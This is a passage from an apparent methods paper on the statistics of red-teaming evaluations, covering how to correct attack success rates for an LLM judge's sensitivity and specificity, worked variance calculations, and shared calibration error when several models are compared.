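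Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, compare the cultural values of twenty models. They write that ranking models requires treating them as clusters, and warn that with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% test can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The warning is reasonable for claims about models in general, such as a correlation between capability and robustness, but it doesn't apply to a ranking of twenty named models, where the items or requests should be the units.

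The wording of a claim should match the choice of which models to resample. Claiming that "these 22 attackers succeeded less often against model X than against model Y" requires no resampling of models, whereas the general claim that "attackers succeed less often against more capable models" requires resampling both attackers and targets, preferably by family.

### The judge as a second ratio

A single HarmBench judge scored every pair in the Panfilov grid. If the judge is too strict or too lenient, all the results shift together, and neither leaving out models nor resampling them can detect the bias.

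In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and responses fixed in Garak, a widely used vulnerability scanner, and changed only the evaluator that decides whether an attack succeeded. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Reported success rates could move by up to 33% in either direction.

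A team can correct for a judge's errors if it knows how often they occur. Let θ be the true success rate. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of true successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of failures that it marks as failures. The rate it reports, p, combines the successes it catches with the failures it wrongly flags:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

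θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which dates from 1978, to language-model judges. They estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set that people have labelled. The result is another ratio estimator, and the same calibration data affect both its numerator and its denominator. With n test responses, m0 labelled failures and m1 labelled successes, the delta method gives a variance of

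[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 responses, so p = 0.12, and 200 labels of each kind give q0 = 0.9 and q1 = 0.8. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.7, or 0.029, because most of the flagged responses are false alarms. The three terms in the brackets are 0.000106, 0.000425 and 0.0000007, so the standard error is 0.033. About 80% of the variance comes from q0 and almost none from q1.

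The uncorrected interval, 0.10 to 0.14, doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues' interval, calculated after adding a few imaginary observations to each count, runs from 0 to 0.088. In their simulations, intervals calculated this way covered the true rate about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never covered it except at a few values of the true rate.

Even unlimited test responses would only reduce the standard error from 0.033 to 0.029. Reallocating the 400 labels by Lee and colleagues' rule, to about 335 failures and 65 successes, would reduce it slightly more, to 0.027.

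When successes are rare, it may be better to use the labels directly. If people labelled 400 responses drawn at random from the test set, the standard error would be about 0.008, a quarter of the corrected judge's. If they instead checked all 120 flagged responses and a random 280 of the rest, the standard error would fall to about 0.006. Lee and colleagues find that a calibrated judge has the greatest advantage when the true rate is near one half. At a rate of 3%, their formula requires a judge with sensitivity and specificity of about 97%. The correction is most useful when a suitable calibration set already exists, or when labelling the team's own responses is impractical.

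The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration and test responses. It allows the true success rate to differ between the two sets, which is an advantage over several rival methods. But a judge could recognize plain refusals well and vague or partial answers poorly, and some models give more vague or partial answers than others. In Erez and colleagues' data, disagreement ranged from 1% in one attack category to 97% in another, so one pair of error rates is unlikely to fit every kind of attack.

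False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so a team reporting ASR@25 should calibrate the verdict on all 25 attempts together rather than on single responses.

### One calibration set for every model

Teams usually calibrate a judge once and use the result for every model, so the corrected rates share the error in q0. For two models that each have a reported rate of 0.12, the errors in their corrected rates have a correlation of 0.80. Averaging over more models doesn't remove this shared error, so the mean of many such rates would still have a standard error of at least 0.029.

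Differences between models are much less affected. For two models with the same judge error rates,

θ₁ − θ₂ = (p₁ − p₂)/(q0 + q1 − 1),

so q0 cancels from the numerator. If the second model has a reported rate of 0.18 on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the corrected difference is 0.086, with a standard error of 0.023. Combining the two models' standard errors as if they were independent would give 0.046, and the difference would no longer be significant.

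A relative rate is more sensitive to error in q0 than the difference is. The corrected ratio of the two models' rates is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25, compared with 0.67 before correction. The corrected ratio would be 0 if q0 were 0.88 instead of 0.90, and 0.40 if q0 were 0.92. Both values of q0 are within one standard error of its estimate. With so many false alarms, the team should report the difference and not the ratio.

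A bootstrap can account for the shared error if each repetition draws one new calibration sample and uses it to correct every model. Drawing a separate sample for each model would treat the errors as independent, which would overstate the uncertainty in differences between models and understate it in averages across models.
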